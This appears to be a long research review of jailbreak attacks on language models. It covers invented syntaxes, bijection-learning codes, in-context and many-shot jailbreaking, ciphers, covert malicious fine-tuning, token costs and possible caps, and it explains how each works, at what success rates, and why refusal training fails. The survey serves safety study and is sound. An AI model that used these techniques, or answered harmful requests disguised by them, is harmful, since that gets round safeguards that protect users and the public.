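The 0% is much easier to believe, because in the StructTransform study the same model gave a harmful answer to only one of 159 plain English requests. The most likely explanation is that the headings "Unsafe" and "Safe" are swapped, which would make the rate for the made-up script 42%. If only the English row is wrong, the rate is 57%. Upadhayay and Behzadan give 57% in their discussion, but they may have copied it from the faulty table.

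Either figure would be a large increase over English, and both are close to the 46.7% that an average random code achieved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The match is reassuring, but the comparison is loose because the requests and the standard of success were different. In *Tongue-Tied*, GPT-4o judged the replies under instructions to count anything potentially harmful as unsafe, and the paper mentions no human review.

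Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model in this experiment because the others that Upadhayay and Behzadan tried, which they don't name, didn't answer coherently. This fits the pattern in bijection learning, where weaker models couldn't follow codes with a high dispersion. Fine-tuning could make up for this difficulty. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 4,000 harmless examples gave 31 unsafe answers to 100 requests in the new language, compared with 7 in English.

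### Has anyone repeated the attack on newer models?

The 86.3% figure is for a model from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a replication of bijection learning on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026, so it is not publicly known whether the same attack would work on that model's successors.

The closest thing to a replication is *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026), which tested the attack on the small open models Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. Only Qwen3 dates from 2025, and it is tiny by current standards. Each model received 100 HarmBench requests under 36 settings, combining six levels of dispersion with six numbers of demonstrations. The table gives the best success rate at each level of dispersion, whatever the number of demonstrations.

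| Target model | Dispersion 0 | 8 | 13 | 16 | 21 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 23% | 15% | 24% | 28% | 17% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models gave harmful answers most often in the first column, where the dispersion is 0 and the "code" is ordinary English. The 81% for Mistral is the paper's best result for bijection learning, but it shows only that Mistral often answers harmful requests in English when they follow a lesson in a code that changes nothing. With a real code, Qwen3 and Llama almost never gave a harmful answer. At a dispersion of 16 or more, the attack worked on Mistral only when the prompt had a single demonstration, but if Mistral were learning the code from the demonstrations, we would expect more of them to raise the success rate.

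Maple and colleagues use these results to criticise how researchers report jailbreaks. They argue that a paper should give the average over all the settings it tried as well as the best result, and should count how many requests succeeded under at least one setting. For Mistral, the average was 15.9%, about a fifth of the best result, and all 100 requests succeeded at least once.

The second of these measures is useful because different settings can work on different requests. But 95 of Mistral's 100 requests had already succeeded in plain English, so real codes added only five. The average is harder to interpret because it depends on which settings the researchers include. An attacker who knows that a model can't read a difficult code won't use one, so including such codes in the average makes the attack look weaker than it would be in practice.

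Larger surveys of newer models have left bijection learning out. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns jailbreak papers into working programs, and used it to run 30 attacks on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The 30 include QueryAttack, which uses known query languages, but not bijection learning.

The set does include a related attack called Mousetrap, which disguises a request and gives the model explicit steps for recovering it. Mousetrap succeeded on 82% of requests with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Most of the other attacks rarely worked on the same model, and the average success rate over all 30 was only 9.13%. At least one model from 2025 would thus still decode a harmful request and answer it, but Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the replies, without the human review that lowered the figures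 for bijection learning.

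## How does it differ from other jailbreaks that work through the prompt's examples?

In an invented-syntax attack, the demonstrations teach the target model a notation and can be completely harmless. In the best-known jailbreaks that rely on demonstrations, the examples show an assistant answering harmful requests, and the target model imitates them. In these jailbreaks, the attacker's own request can stay in plain English.

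Suppose a prompt contains fifty ordinary questions, each answered in rhyme, and then a new question. A model that continues the pattern will answer in rhyme too. It already knew the language of the questions, so the examples taught it only how to behave. The examples in the toy syntax for capital cities teach the model what `~>` means, without teaching it to do anything it would otherwise refuse. To teach a model to comply with harmful requests through examples, an attacker needs a set of harmful answers, which they have to write or get from another model.

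### The In-Context Attack

The In-Context Attack, which Wei and colleagues published in 2023, is the simplest attack that teaches a model to comply by example. They picked 20 harmful requests from AdvBench at random and used an older attack to get answers to them from Vicuna, a small open model. They then put up to 20 of these exchanges in the prompt before the real request. The exchanges could be unrelated to that request, and the same set worked for many requests and models.

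| Demonstrations | Vicuna 7B, AdvBench | GPT-4, AdvBench | GPT-4, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| 5 | 45% | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 87% | 46% | 32% |
| 15 | 89% | 79% | 55% |
| 20 | did not fit | 81% | 65% |

Five demonstrations had almost no effect on GPT-4, but ten got harmful answers to nearly half of the AdvBench requests. The AdvBench figures may overstate the attack's success, because the demonstrations came from the same collection as the test requests and some may have closely resembled them. This is less of a concern for the HarmBench figures.

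Wei and colleagues also offer a theory of why so few demonstrations could be enough. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a harmful distribution, with a small weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. A harmful answer in the prompt is more likely under the harmful distribution, so each one shifts weight towards it. If the logarithm of that likelihood ratio is always above Δ, it is enough to have

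k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) ÷ Δ

demonstrations to bring the expected harmfulness of the reply within ε of what the harmful distribution alone would produce. Safety training makes λ smaller, but the formula contains only its logarithm. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, it gives 10 demonstrations if λ is one in a thousand and 17 if λ is one in a million. The theory assumes that demonstrations change only the weights of the two distributions and leave the distributions themselves alone, which is a strong simplification.

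### Many-shot jailbreaking

Small context windows kept the In-Context Attack short. Once windows grew, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea with hundreds of demonstrations. The harmful questions and answers came from a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. The researchers shuffled them, laid them out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, added the real request at the end, and sent everything to the target model as a single prompt. Like bijection learning, the standard form of the attack needs an API that accepts a made-up dialogue.

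The researchers ran most of their tests on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. In one test, the questions were harmless and the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting the person who asked. With about eight demonstrations, more than half of the replies contained insults, and with 256, more than 90% did. In another test, the demonstrations showed yes-or-no questions answered the way a psychopath might answer them. Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all took on this personality almost completely when given enough demonstrations.

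An attacker who wants dangerous knowledge may have no examples of it to show the model, so Anil and colleagues also tested demonstrations on subjects other than the one requested. For requests about deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone failed, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as ones that included it. The model evidently learned to answer harmful requests more generally when the examples were varied, but not when they covered a single subject.

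Some of the team tested the attack separately on HarmBench with their own code. With 128 demonstrations, it succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for PAIR, the best earlier result on that model. Anthropic briefed other developers before publication and put mitigations in place, according to its announcement of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

### The power law

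Anil and colleagues found that the attack improved with the number of demonstrations in a regular way:

average of −log P = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations and P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply. The quantity −log P is 0 when the reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely, so a lower value means a stronger attack. K is a lower limit on −log P, however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

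If K is 0, the formula gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. The exponent α is the steepness of that line and measures how quickly the model learns from additional demonstrations. Each doubling of n multiplies −log P by 2^(−α). C sets the height of the line, which the researchers call the intercept and interpret as a measure of how likely the harmful reply is with no demonstrations. However, the formula is undefined at n = 0, and C is the height at one demonstration. An appendix to the paper gives a modified law that covers zero.

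The paper's figures for requests about deception are an example of such a curve. Each percentage is the share of Claude 2.0's replies that were harmful, and the last column converts it to the scale used in the law.

| Demonstrations | Harmful replies | −ln(share) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39% | 5.55 |
| 8 | 1.17% | 4.45 |
| 16 | 5.86% | 2.84 |
| 32 | 18.36% | 1.70 |
| 64 | 36.72% | 1.00 |
| 128 | 51.17% | 0.67 |
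| 205 | 72.66% | 0.32 |

From 8 to 128 demonstrations, each doubling multiplies the value in the last column by 0.59 to 0.67, so the values roughly follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.68. Extending this trend to 205 demonstrations predicts harmful replies to about 62% of requests, below the 73% that the researchers observed.

This conversion is only an illustration, because Anil and colleagues fitted their law to the probabilities of particular replies, not to these rates. All the percentages are multiples of 1/256, so each probably comes from 256 prompts, which would make the 0.39% in the top row a single harmful reply. That rate is the same for one, two and four demonstrations, so it can't show whether the extra demonstrations had any effect. Probabilities can, even when a harmful reply is still very unlikely.

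The two parameters have different consequences for safety. If training doubled C and left the exponent at 0.68, the attacker could compensate with about 2.8 times as many demonstrations, since 2^(1/0.68) ≈ 2.8. If training reduced the exponent to zero, more demonstrations would not help at all. The ordinary safety training the researchers examined mostly moved the intercept.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger power-law exponents, so they learned the bad behaviour faster. The researchers also found power laws on six harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions. They take this as some evidence that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to remove one without damaging the other. Ackerman and Panickssery, one of whom also worked on the original study, found the same kind of power law for Llama 3.1 8B.

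The measured curve is less favourable to the attacker than the theory of Wei and colleagues, in which each added demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the harmful distribution by at least a fixed factor. The measured curve follows a power law, so the attacker must double the number of demonstrations for each fixed proportional improvement. The two studies describe slightly different quantities, but the contrast suggests that later demonstrations add less evidence than Wei and colleagues assume.

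### When the demonstrations teach a format as well

Anil and colleagues also changed the labels that mark who is speaking. They swapped the user's label with the assistant's, translated both into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The exponent stayed about the same, but the intercept shifted, apparently in the attacker's favour. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar labels may have made the prompt less like the text used in safety training.

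In a further test on harmless conversations, they replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal representations of these words came to resemble those of the real labels. The model had learned an invented notation from the conversation without being given a definition. A prompt can teach notation and behaviour at the same time, so the two kinds of attack differ only in emphasis.

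### Later variants

Researchers then tried to get the same effect from fewer demonstrations. *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024) describes an attack that worked with eight. It stayed effective after the researchers removed demonstrations that resembled the request, and most of the harmful replies were not close copies of the demonstrations. This partly answers the doubt about the In-Context Attack's results on AdvBench, because it shows that such attacks don't depend on showing the model a near-identical answer.

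*PANDAS* (2025) improved on many-shot jailbreaking and, with 64 demonstrations, succeeded on more than 60% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B on each of its three test sets. More demonstrations usually make such attacks more successful, but the paper also found cases in which adding them did not help. It suggests one possible reason is that developers had trained a model on attacks of a particular length.

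*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) applied the approach to models that process both text and images. The attack succeeded more often with more harmful demonstrations on every model it tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. It succeeded less often when harmless demonstrations made up a larger share of the prompt. This fits the idea, shared by Wei and colleagues, that each demonstration is evidence for either harmful or harmless behaviour.

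### A security company's claim about 2026 models

The security company Adversa AI says it has found a much stronger attack of this family. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) present the harmful request as an exercise with two made-up operators, whose meaning the model has to infer from about ten examples, some harmless and some harmful. The attack therefore teaches both a small notation and a behaviour, but the notation doesn't disguise the request, which stays in plain English.

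Their experiments on GPT-5.4 tried to separate the two lessons, with 50 attempts per condition. The attack succeeded in 58% of attempts when it used both the operators and harmful examples. It never succeeded when the same examples were written as ordinary questions and answers, or when the operators were used without harmful examples, so both parts were necessary. In an invented-syntax attack the lesson can be harmless, probably because the notation also changes how the request looks.

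The harmless examples made this attack more successful, the opposite of their effect in the multimodal study. The attack succeeded in 14% of attempts without them and in 94% in the best condition with them. Polyakov and Kuznetsov think the model needed them to work out what the operators meant. When a jailbreak's examples only teach the model to comply, there are no operators to work out, and harmless examples only weaken the pattern of compliance.

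They also conclude that developers have hardened frontier models against ordinary harmful demonstrations. The 0% result is weak evidence for this, because that condition used only three harmful examples. Even the 2023 version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to just 1% of AdvBench requests after five examples, and its resistance broke down only with ten or more.

The company's results for the same model differ enormously from test to test.

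| Test on GPT-5.4 | Attempts | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Five requests, best condition (April 2026) | 50 | 100% |
| Twenty requests (April 2026) | 200 | 24% |
| Survey of ten models (April 2026) | 172 | 1.7% |
| Survey with ten versions of the attack (May 2026) | 250 | 66.4% |

These are shares of attempts, not of requests. In the test with twenty requests, twelve drew a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts, an attack success rate of 60%. Different requests and versions of the attack may explain some of the spread, but April's survey used what Polyakov and Kuznetsov call their optimal configuration and got only 1.7%. The introduction to the May paper, *100 AI Models against IICL attack* (Adversa AI, 2026), repeats the 100% and the 24% but not the 1.7%.

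The May paper compares the new attack with older ones on 100 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The new attack succeeded in 24.3% of attempts, many-shot jailbreaking in 1.6% and the In-Context Attack in 1.1%. These figures deserve caution because they come from only five requests, and the company reached most of the models through OpenRouter, whose filters it couldn't separate from the models' own refusals. The paper also says it ran the five older attacks on all 100 combinations, which would take 12,500 attempts, but its budget lists 5,216, on "the most-vulnerable subset".

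The comparison may also be unfair to many-shot jailbreaking. *100 AI Models against IICL attack* describes it as using "20+ harmful demonstrations", and an attack of that size rarely worked on Claude 2.0. If the company used about 20, its 1.6% result is weak evidence of what hundreds would do to a current model.

The judging is less of a concern, because Adversa's judge model and the HarmBench judge agreed on 97.9% of the replies, although no people checked a sample. The claim mainly lacks a test by someone outside the company. The closest outside work that Polyakov and Kuznetsov cite is by Guo and colleagues (2025), who also used operators and a mixture of harmless and harmful content. But in that attack the model makes up the harmful questions it answers, so the attack's success doesn't confirm that an attacker can get an answer to a chosen request.

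### Ciphers the model already knows

CipherChat, which Yuan, Jiao and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks more like bijection learning. It encodes the request in a cipher such as Morse code or a Caesar shift and, according to Polyakov and Kuznetsov, adds a few demonstrations in the same cipher. A Caesar shift moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "capital" into `fdslwdo`.

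In the terms of bijection learning, this shift cipher is a letter code with a dispersion of 26. But there are only 25 possible shifts, and a large model has seen them in its training text, so the demonstrations only have to show it which cipher to use, not teach the cipher from scratch. Because the demonstrations are themselves harmful exchanges, they also teach the model to comply. The attack fails if the target model never learned the cipher well enough, whereas every model has to learn a random code from the prompt.

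CodeChameleon, another attack that Polyakov and Kuznetsov describe, falls between the two. It uses its own encryption and includes the decryption function in the prompt as code. The encryption may be new to the model, but it is defined in a familiar programming language.

CipherChat was the most successful of the older attacks in Adversa's May comparison, working in 6.7% of attempts. DeepSeek R1-0528, Tencent's HunYuan 3 and Qwen3 Max Think, three of the models most vulnerable to Adversa's own attack, were also partly vulnerable to the cipher. All three can reason at length before they answer, which may help them decode it, but three models are too few to establish that.

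### Languages taught by fine-tuning

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can teach it a language by changing its weights, as Upadhayay and Behzadan did with harmless text in the main experiments of *Tongue-Tied*. The attacker can then write a short prompt in that language, without the table of letters or the examples.

Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, used an encoding to hide harmful training data. They first taught GPT-4 the encoding, then trained it on harmful requests and answers written in it. Each training example looked innocuous on its own, yet the resulting model acted on harmful encoded instructions 99% of the time. This encoding has to get past the developer's checks on training data as well as the model's refusals.

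Only fine-tuning has effects that last beyond the conversation, but examples in the prompt may change what happens inside the model in a similar way. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that harmful demonstrations gradually move the model's internal representation of a request away from the region associated with refusal. It interprets this drift as temporary fine-tuning that happens while the model reads the prompt.

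The table compares the attacks by what they teach and what they require.

| Attack | What it teaches | Are the examples harmful? | Where the learning happens | What it needs from the target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented syntax | A new sentence form | They needn't be | In the prompt | The ability to follow new rules |
| Bijection learning | A new spelling | No | In the prompt | The ability to read and write an unfamiliar code |
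| In-Context Attack | Compliance | Yes | In the prompt | Room for about 10 to 20 exchanges |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Compliance | Yes | In the prompt | A long context window and, in its standard form, an API that accepts a made-up dialogue |
| Involuntary in-context learning | Two operators and compliance | Some of them | In the prompt | The ability to infer the operators from examples |
| CipherChat | Compliance in a known cipher | Yes, in cipher | Cipher in earlier training, compliance in the prompt | Prior knowledge of the cipher |
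| *Tongue-Tied*, main experiments | An unfamiliar language | No | In the weights | Access to fine-tuning |
| Covert malicious fine-tuning | An encoding, then compliance in it | Yes, in the second stage, but encoded | In the weights | Access to fine-tuning |

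## How many tokens do these attacks need, and where are they spent?

An invented syntax takes far fewer tokens to teach than a random code. In the StructTransform study, prompts containing the definition of Sylph or Symlogix were more than 800 tokens long. According to Huang and colleagues, a bijection-learning prompt with ten demonstrations takes roughly 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, so 20 attempts at one request use roughly 500,000 to 1 million input tokens.

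### Where the tokens go

These attacks can use tokens in five ways. Every prompt must contain the teaching text. If there is an attack model, it writes the restated request. The target model writes a reply, and some models first generate hidden reasoning, which the user doesn't see but usually pays for. The attacker may also repeat all of this several times.

| Part of the token budget | Invented syntax (StructTransform) | Random code (bijection learning) |
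|---|---|---|
| Teaching text | More than 800 tokens, sent to both models | About 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, sent to the target model |
| Attack model's output | At most 2,048 tokens | None |
| Target model's reply | At most 1,024 tokens | At most 2,048 tokens |
| Hidden reasoning | None on Llama 3.2 90B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None |
| Attempts per request | Up to 10 | 20 on the Claude models, 36 on GPT-4o-mini, 40 on GPT-4o |

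The attack model's output counts twice, because the attack model writes the restated request and the target model then reads it. For one request, the budget is therefore

total = n × (T₁ + W + T₂ + W + H + R)

where n is the number of attempts, T₁ and T₂ are the lessons for the attack model and the target model, W is the restated request, H is the hidden reasoning and R is the reply. If each lesson is 800 tokens and every output reaches its limit, ten attempts with an invented syntax use about 67,000 tokens. Twenty attempts at bijection learning use about 540,000 to 1,040,000, or 8 to 15 times as many.

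The two attacks also use their tokens differently. In bijection learning, the prompt takes up at least 92% of the tokens, even if the reply reaches its length limit. With an invented syntax, the two lessons take up only about a quarter of the 67,000 tokens, and most of the rest go to writing and reading the restated request. These shares are rough, because the outputs may have been much shorter than their limits.

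An attacker who uses an API pays for these tokens, while the provider bears most of the cost for an attacker with a chat subscription. Providers also pay for any guard models. In one of the defences that Huang and colleagues tested, an input guard and an output guard each process the whole conversation. With a 50,000-token prompt, the target model and the two guards together process about 150,000 tokens per attempt.

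### The longer output limit was for the attack model

Yoosuf and colleagues normally let the attack model generate up to 1,024 tokens, but they doubled this to 2,048 for the two invented syntaxes. Their paper lists a limit of 1,024 tokens for all the target models and mentions no exception. The doubled limit is therefore evidence that writing the attack may take more tokens, but not that the target model needs a long reply to answer in a language it has just learned.

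These settings come from the February version of the paper. The abstract that Yoosuf and colleagues published in September mentions no token limits and does not suggest that the target models needed longer replies.

Yoosuf and colleagues say only that they used the higher limit for attacks "requiring full definitions of novel syntaxes". An output limit doesn't apply to the prompt, so putting the definition there wouldn't have required a higher one. The attack model may have repeated the definition in its output. An 800-token definition plus a restated request of 1,024 tokens would total 1,824, which fits under the higher limit but not the lower one. The restated requests may also have been long. A limit that is too low would cut off some restated requests and make the attack look weaker than it is.

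The 2,048-token limit is a poor guide to how long the restated requests were, because a one-sentence request of 30 tokens could grow almost seventyfold before reaching it. The authors acknowledge that rewriting requests in another syntax might take many more tokens than ordinary language.

Restating a request cost almost nothing, whatever the true length. DeepSeek V3, the attack model, was priced at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. At those prices, ten restatements would cost less than one cent if each used an 800-token prompt and the full 2,048 tokens of output. Yoosuf and colleagues nevertheless give the longer prompts as a reason for testing only two invented syntaxes. At 800 tokens per prompt, ten attempts at all 159 requests would send the target model about 1.3 million tokens, and bijection learning can use nearly that many on one request.

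### Why is one lesson so much longer than the other?

The bijection-learning prompt is roughly 30 to 60 times as long as an 800-token prompt, mostly because it teaches by long examples. Ten passages, each given in English and again in code, make up most of it. A syntax definition can state a rule once and illustrate it with a short query.

Encoded text also takes more tokens than the English it replaces. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has whole tokens for common English words because they appear often in training text, but it splits a random string of letters or numbers into small pieces.

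This probably explains why the estimate for the prompt ranges from 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. Because the passages stayed the same, only the code and the target model's tokenizer could change the total. The English half of the lesson takes about the same number of tokens with every code, so if both ends of the range describe real prompts, the codes that used the most tokens must have needed at least twice as many for the same text as those that used the fewest.

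The target model also has to learn a different skill, since answering in a random code requires it to spell hundreds of words correctly in that code, whereas an invented syntax mainly requires it to read one request. Its answer can be mostly ordinary words, as in `:Canberra:` from the toy syntax. The extra tokens are all in the definition, and the request can even be shorter, since `Australia ~>` needs fewer words than the English question.

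Teaching a code may not require 25,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues found no benefit from more than ten demonstrations, but this doesn't show that the passages had to be so long. They also suggest that fine-tuning an open model on such codes could remove the need for demonstrations, but they don't test this. The made-up script in *Tongue-Tied* is better evidence that a shorter lesson can work, because its prompt had only a table and a few short questions and answers.

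### The cost of failed attempts

Yoosuf and colleagues measure an attack's efficiency by the average number of attempts per successful request. For Sylph on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that average is 2.27. It understates the tokens the attack needs because it excludes the requests that never succeeded, which used most of them. The 15 successes took about 34 prompts. If the other 144 requests each used all ten attempts, they took 1,440 prompts, and the attack needed about 98 prompts for each success.

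The table gives the same kind of estimate for the other invented-syntax attacks without extra disguises. The token counts are based on an assumed prompt length of 800 tokens, the minimum. The range for bijection learning follows from its success rates after one, six and 20 attempts. All the figures are for an attacker who stops working on a request after the first success.

| Attack | Target model | Prompts per successful request | Target model's input tokens per successful request |
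|---|---|---|---|
| Symlogix | Llama 3.2 90B | 3 | 2,400 |
| Sylph | Llama 3.2 90B | 5 | 4,300 |
| Symlogix | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35 | 28,000 |
| Sylph | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 79,000 |
| Bijection learning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 to 8 | 130,000 to 420,000 |

On Claude, bijection learning needed far fewer prompts per success than either syntax, but more tokens. A limit on messages would therefore hinder Sylph more, while a limit on tokens would hinder bijection learning more. The two studies used different requests and standards of success, so only large differences in the table are informative.

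Later attempts at bijection learning were also less productive than early ones. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempts 7 to 20 raised the success rate from 73.8% to 86.3%, but they could add 350,000 to 700,000 input tokens for each request that had not yet succeeded. An attacker who sends all 20 prompts at once saves time but uses the tokens for all of them, even if fewer would have been enough.

An attack that confuses the target model can use more output tokens per failure than one the model refuses. A refusal is usually a sentence or two, whereas a confused model may repeat a word or symbol until it reaches the output limit.

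### How a code shortens the answer

An output limit counts tokens, however little each one conveys. If a code uses r times as many tokens as plain text, a limit of L tokens leaves room for

content = L ÷ r

tokens of plain text. With L = 1,024 and r = 4, this is 256 tokens, or somewhat under 200 English words. The answer may then stop before it reaches anything useful.

Counting tokens by hand gives a rough idea of r. The sentence "the capital of australia is canberra" has six words and 31 letters. Suppose a tokenizer uses one token for each English word, one for every two letters of a scrambled word (rounded up), and one for each two-digit number.

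| Version of the sentence | Tokens | r | Content that fits into 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Every letter replaced by another letter: `uif dbqjubm pg bvtusbmjb jt dbocfssb` | 17 | 2.8 | 361 |
| Every letter replaced by a two-digit number | 31 | 5.2 | 198 |

This is an illustration, not a measurement, because real tokenizers split text differently. If a tokenizer also counted each space between the numbers as a token, r for the last version would be about 10.

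The codes that Huang and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed slightly fewer tokens than the last row. They changed 16 of the 26 letters, so about 19 of the 31 letters in the example would become numbers. The other 12 would take between 1 and 12 tokens, depending on how they were grouped, which gives an r of about 3.3 to 5.2. With r = 4, the study's 2,048-token limit left room for 512 tokens of content.

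This calculation matters less for an invented syntax. A few operators and brackets around an answer in ordinary words add little to its length, so r may be close to 1. r could be higher if the syntax needed a symbol or label for every part of the answer, but the limits in the StructTransform study don't show how much of each reply was notation.

### Hidden reasoning

Most experiments with invented languages used models that answer directly, so hidden reasoning added no tokens. The exception is OpenAI's o1, which Yoosuf and colleagues included in their benchmark. It generated so many tokens, and was so expensive, that they did not run every attack on every request.

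They first tried the combined Cypher attack, the most successful one on Claude, on o1 with all 159 requests. They then tried combined SQL on the requests that had failed, JSON on those that still failed, and an invented syntax on the rest. The published success rates imply that this took about 340 prompts, compared with 1,272 for running all eight of the benchmark's attacks on every request.

The saving made the results less informative about invented syntaxes. The invented syntax was tried last, on only the roughly 43 requests where three other attacks had already failed, and it succeeded on about eight. That result doesn't show how it would have done on the full set.

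Hidden reasoning can also use up the output limit. A reasoning model might decode a coded request, draft an answer in English, and then translate the answer into the code. If the draft is as long as the final content and the limit covers both, the content that fits is L ÷ (1 + r). With L = 1,024 and r = 4, the content that fits falls from 256 tokens to about 205, before counting tokens the model spends on decoding the request or checking its spelling.

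The StructTransform paper lists a limit of 1,024 generated tokens for o1 as well, but doesn't specify whether this includes reasoning tokens. If it does, o1 may have run out of tokens on some attempts before it began its visible answer. Those attempts would look like resistance to the attack, even though they could have succeeded with a higher limit.

### How output limits distort the success rate

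The success rate depends on where a reply is cut off as well as on what the model would have written, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of replies in HarmBench at 512 tokens.

A fixed token limit makes sense for attacks that elicit answers in plain English, but it is less fair to attacks that elicit encoded answers, because the same number of tokens holds less content. With r = 4, a limit of 512 would leave 128 tokens of content, perhaps enough for an introduction and the first step of an explanation. Huang and colleagues allowed four times the HarmBench limit, which at r = 4 would give an encoded answer as much room for content as HarmBench gives an English one.

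The effect of cutting a reply short also depends on the judge. HarmBench's judge may still count half an answer as a success, but the stricter human review in the bijection-learning study is less likely to. A low limit on reply length would therefore probably lower bijection learning's success rate more than StructTransform's, even if it removed the same share of content from both.

A low limit can also make an attack look stronger. A model sometimes starts to go along with a request and refuses later. If the limit cuts off the reply before the refusal, the judge scores only the cooperative opening. Scoring methods that search for stock refusal phrases are especially prone to this error, because they would count the shortened reply as a success even if it contained nothing harmful.

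A paper that compares a coded attack with an English one should report the decoded length of the answers and the share that reached the token limit. Without those numbers, a reader can't tell whether a harder code failed because the model couldn't understand it or because the answer no longer fitted within the limit.

### Would a cap on prompts stop the attack?

Small context windows used to be an accidental defence against long lessons. Llama 2's window held only 4,096 tokens, which limited how many demonstrations Anil and colleagues could use in many-shot jailbreaking attacks on it. A standard bijection-learning prompt would have been far too long for that window, but an 800-token definition would have filled only about a fifth of it.

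A provider could recreate that defence by capping prompt length. A cap of 20,000 tokens would block the ten-demonstration prompts from the bijection-learning study, but it would also stop ordinary users from submitting a book or a large codebase and would cut off long conversations. Current models from OpenAI and Anthropic have windows of about a million tokens, 98% of which would become unusable.

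To stop Sylph and Symlogix as well, the cap would have to be below about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 English words. This would rule out much of what people use language models for, including summarising a report or checking a contract. The cap would also have to apply to the whole conversation, because an attacker could get around a per-message cap by spreading the lesson over several messages.

Attackers could also respond to a cap by shortening the lesson. Anil and colleagues found that many-shot jailbreaking needed less context when combined with other jailbreaks. Many-shot jailbreaking teaches the model to comply rather than to use a new language, so the result may not apply directly. But the short lesson in *Tongue-Tied* also suggests that attackers would soon get around a cap set just below the length of a published prompt.

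### Would a cap on replies stop it?

A cap on reply length restricts random codes more than invented syntaxes, because less content fits in a coded reply. But this hardly matters at today's output limits. A limit of 128,000 tokens leaves room for 32,000 tokens of content when r = 4 and 12,800 when r = 10, both much longer than the replies in these experiments.

A provider would have to cap replies at 400 tokens to keep a coded answer below 100 tokens of content at r = 4. Ordinary users would then get about 300 words at a time, too few for many reports or programs. An attacker could still ask for the next part of an answer, although the model would have to process the lesson again each time. Some harmful answers are also short enough to fit under any useful cap.

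A cap on the target model's replies would not limit the attack model, which had the larger generation budget in the StructTransform study. The attacker chooses the attack model and can run it on another company's service, so the target model's developer has no control over the attack model's output limit.

### Prices and prompt caching

Cost may discourage researchers who test hundreds of requests on several models, but it is less of a deterrent to someone who wants one answer. The input tokens for 20 bijection-learning attempts would cost $1.50 to $3 at an illustrative price of $3 per million, or 7 to 14 cents at the price Yoosuf and colleagues give for DeepSeek V3.

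Prompt caching can lower the price further. When several prompts start with the same text, a provider can store its processed form for reuse and usually charges less for those tokens. The definition of an invented syntax stays the same from one attempt to the next, so an attacker can save money by putting it first. But in bijection learning, a new code changes the table near the start of the prompt, and caching saves little on anything after that point.

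An attacker who keeps one code for many requests would save much more. Suppose a lesson has 50,000 tokens and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Sending the lesson with 320 requests would use 16 million tokens, but if it stayed in the cache throughout, they would cost about as much as 1.6 million uncached tokens. One fixed code worked about as well as the average random code on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so reusing a code might not lower the success rate of each attempt by much.

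Ordinary users also benefit from caching when they ask many questions about one long document or send the same instructions with every request, so a surcharge on long or repeated prompts would affect them too. Limits on total tokens per account would be less disruptive and could slow an attacker who makes dozens of attempts at many requests. But a legitimate user who fills a current context window once also uses about a million tokens, which is enough for 20 attempts at one request.

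## Why does an invented language get past refusal training?

Researchers have proposed three explanations. A model's abilities may extend beyond what its safety training covers, decoding the language may leave the model too little capacity to notice harm, or refusals may depend on English words. The published evidence fits the first explanation best but doesn't rule out the second. The third has little support outside fine-tuned models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons safeguards fail "remain insufficiently understood".

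### The three explanations

The first explanation is what Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken*. A model sees far more varied text in pretraining than in safety training, so it learns abilities that safety training never covers. Their main example is Base64, which GPT-4 probably learned to read from pretraining text, while its safety training probably contained no requests written that way. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns it contains. Yoosuf and colleagues similarly argue that it relies on token patterns and misses harmful concepts.

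The original definition doesn't quite cover an invented language. It describes inputs that are outside safety training but within the scope of the pretraining text, and no training text contained Sylph or a freshly generated random code. Pretraining did supply the general ability to learn a notation from a prompt, so the explanation still works if safety training didn't keep up with that ability.

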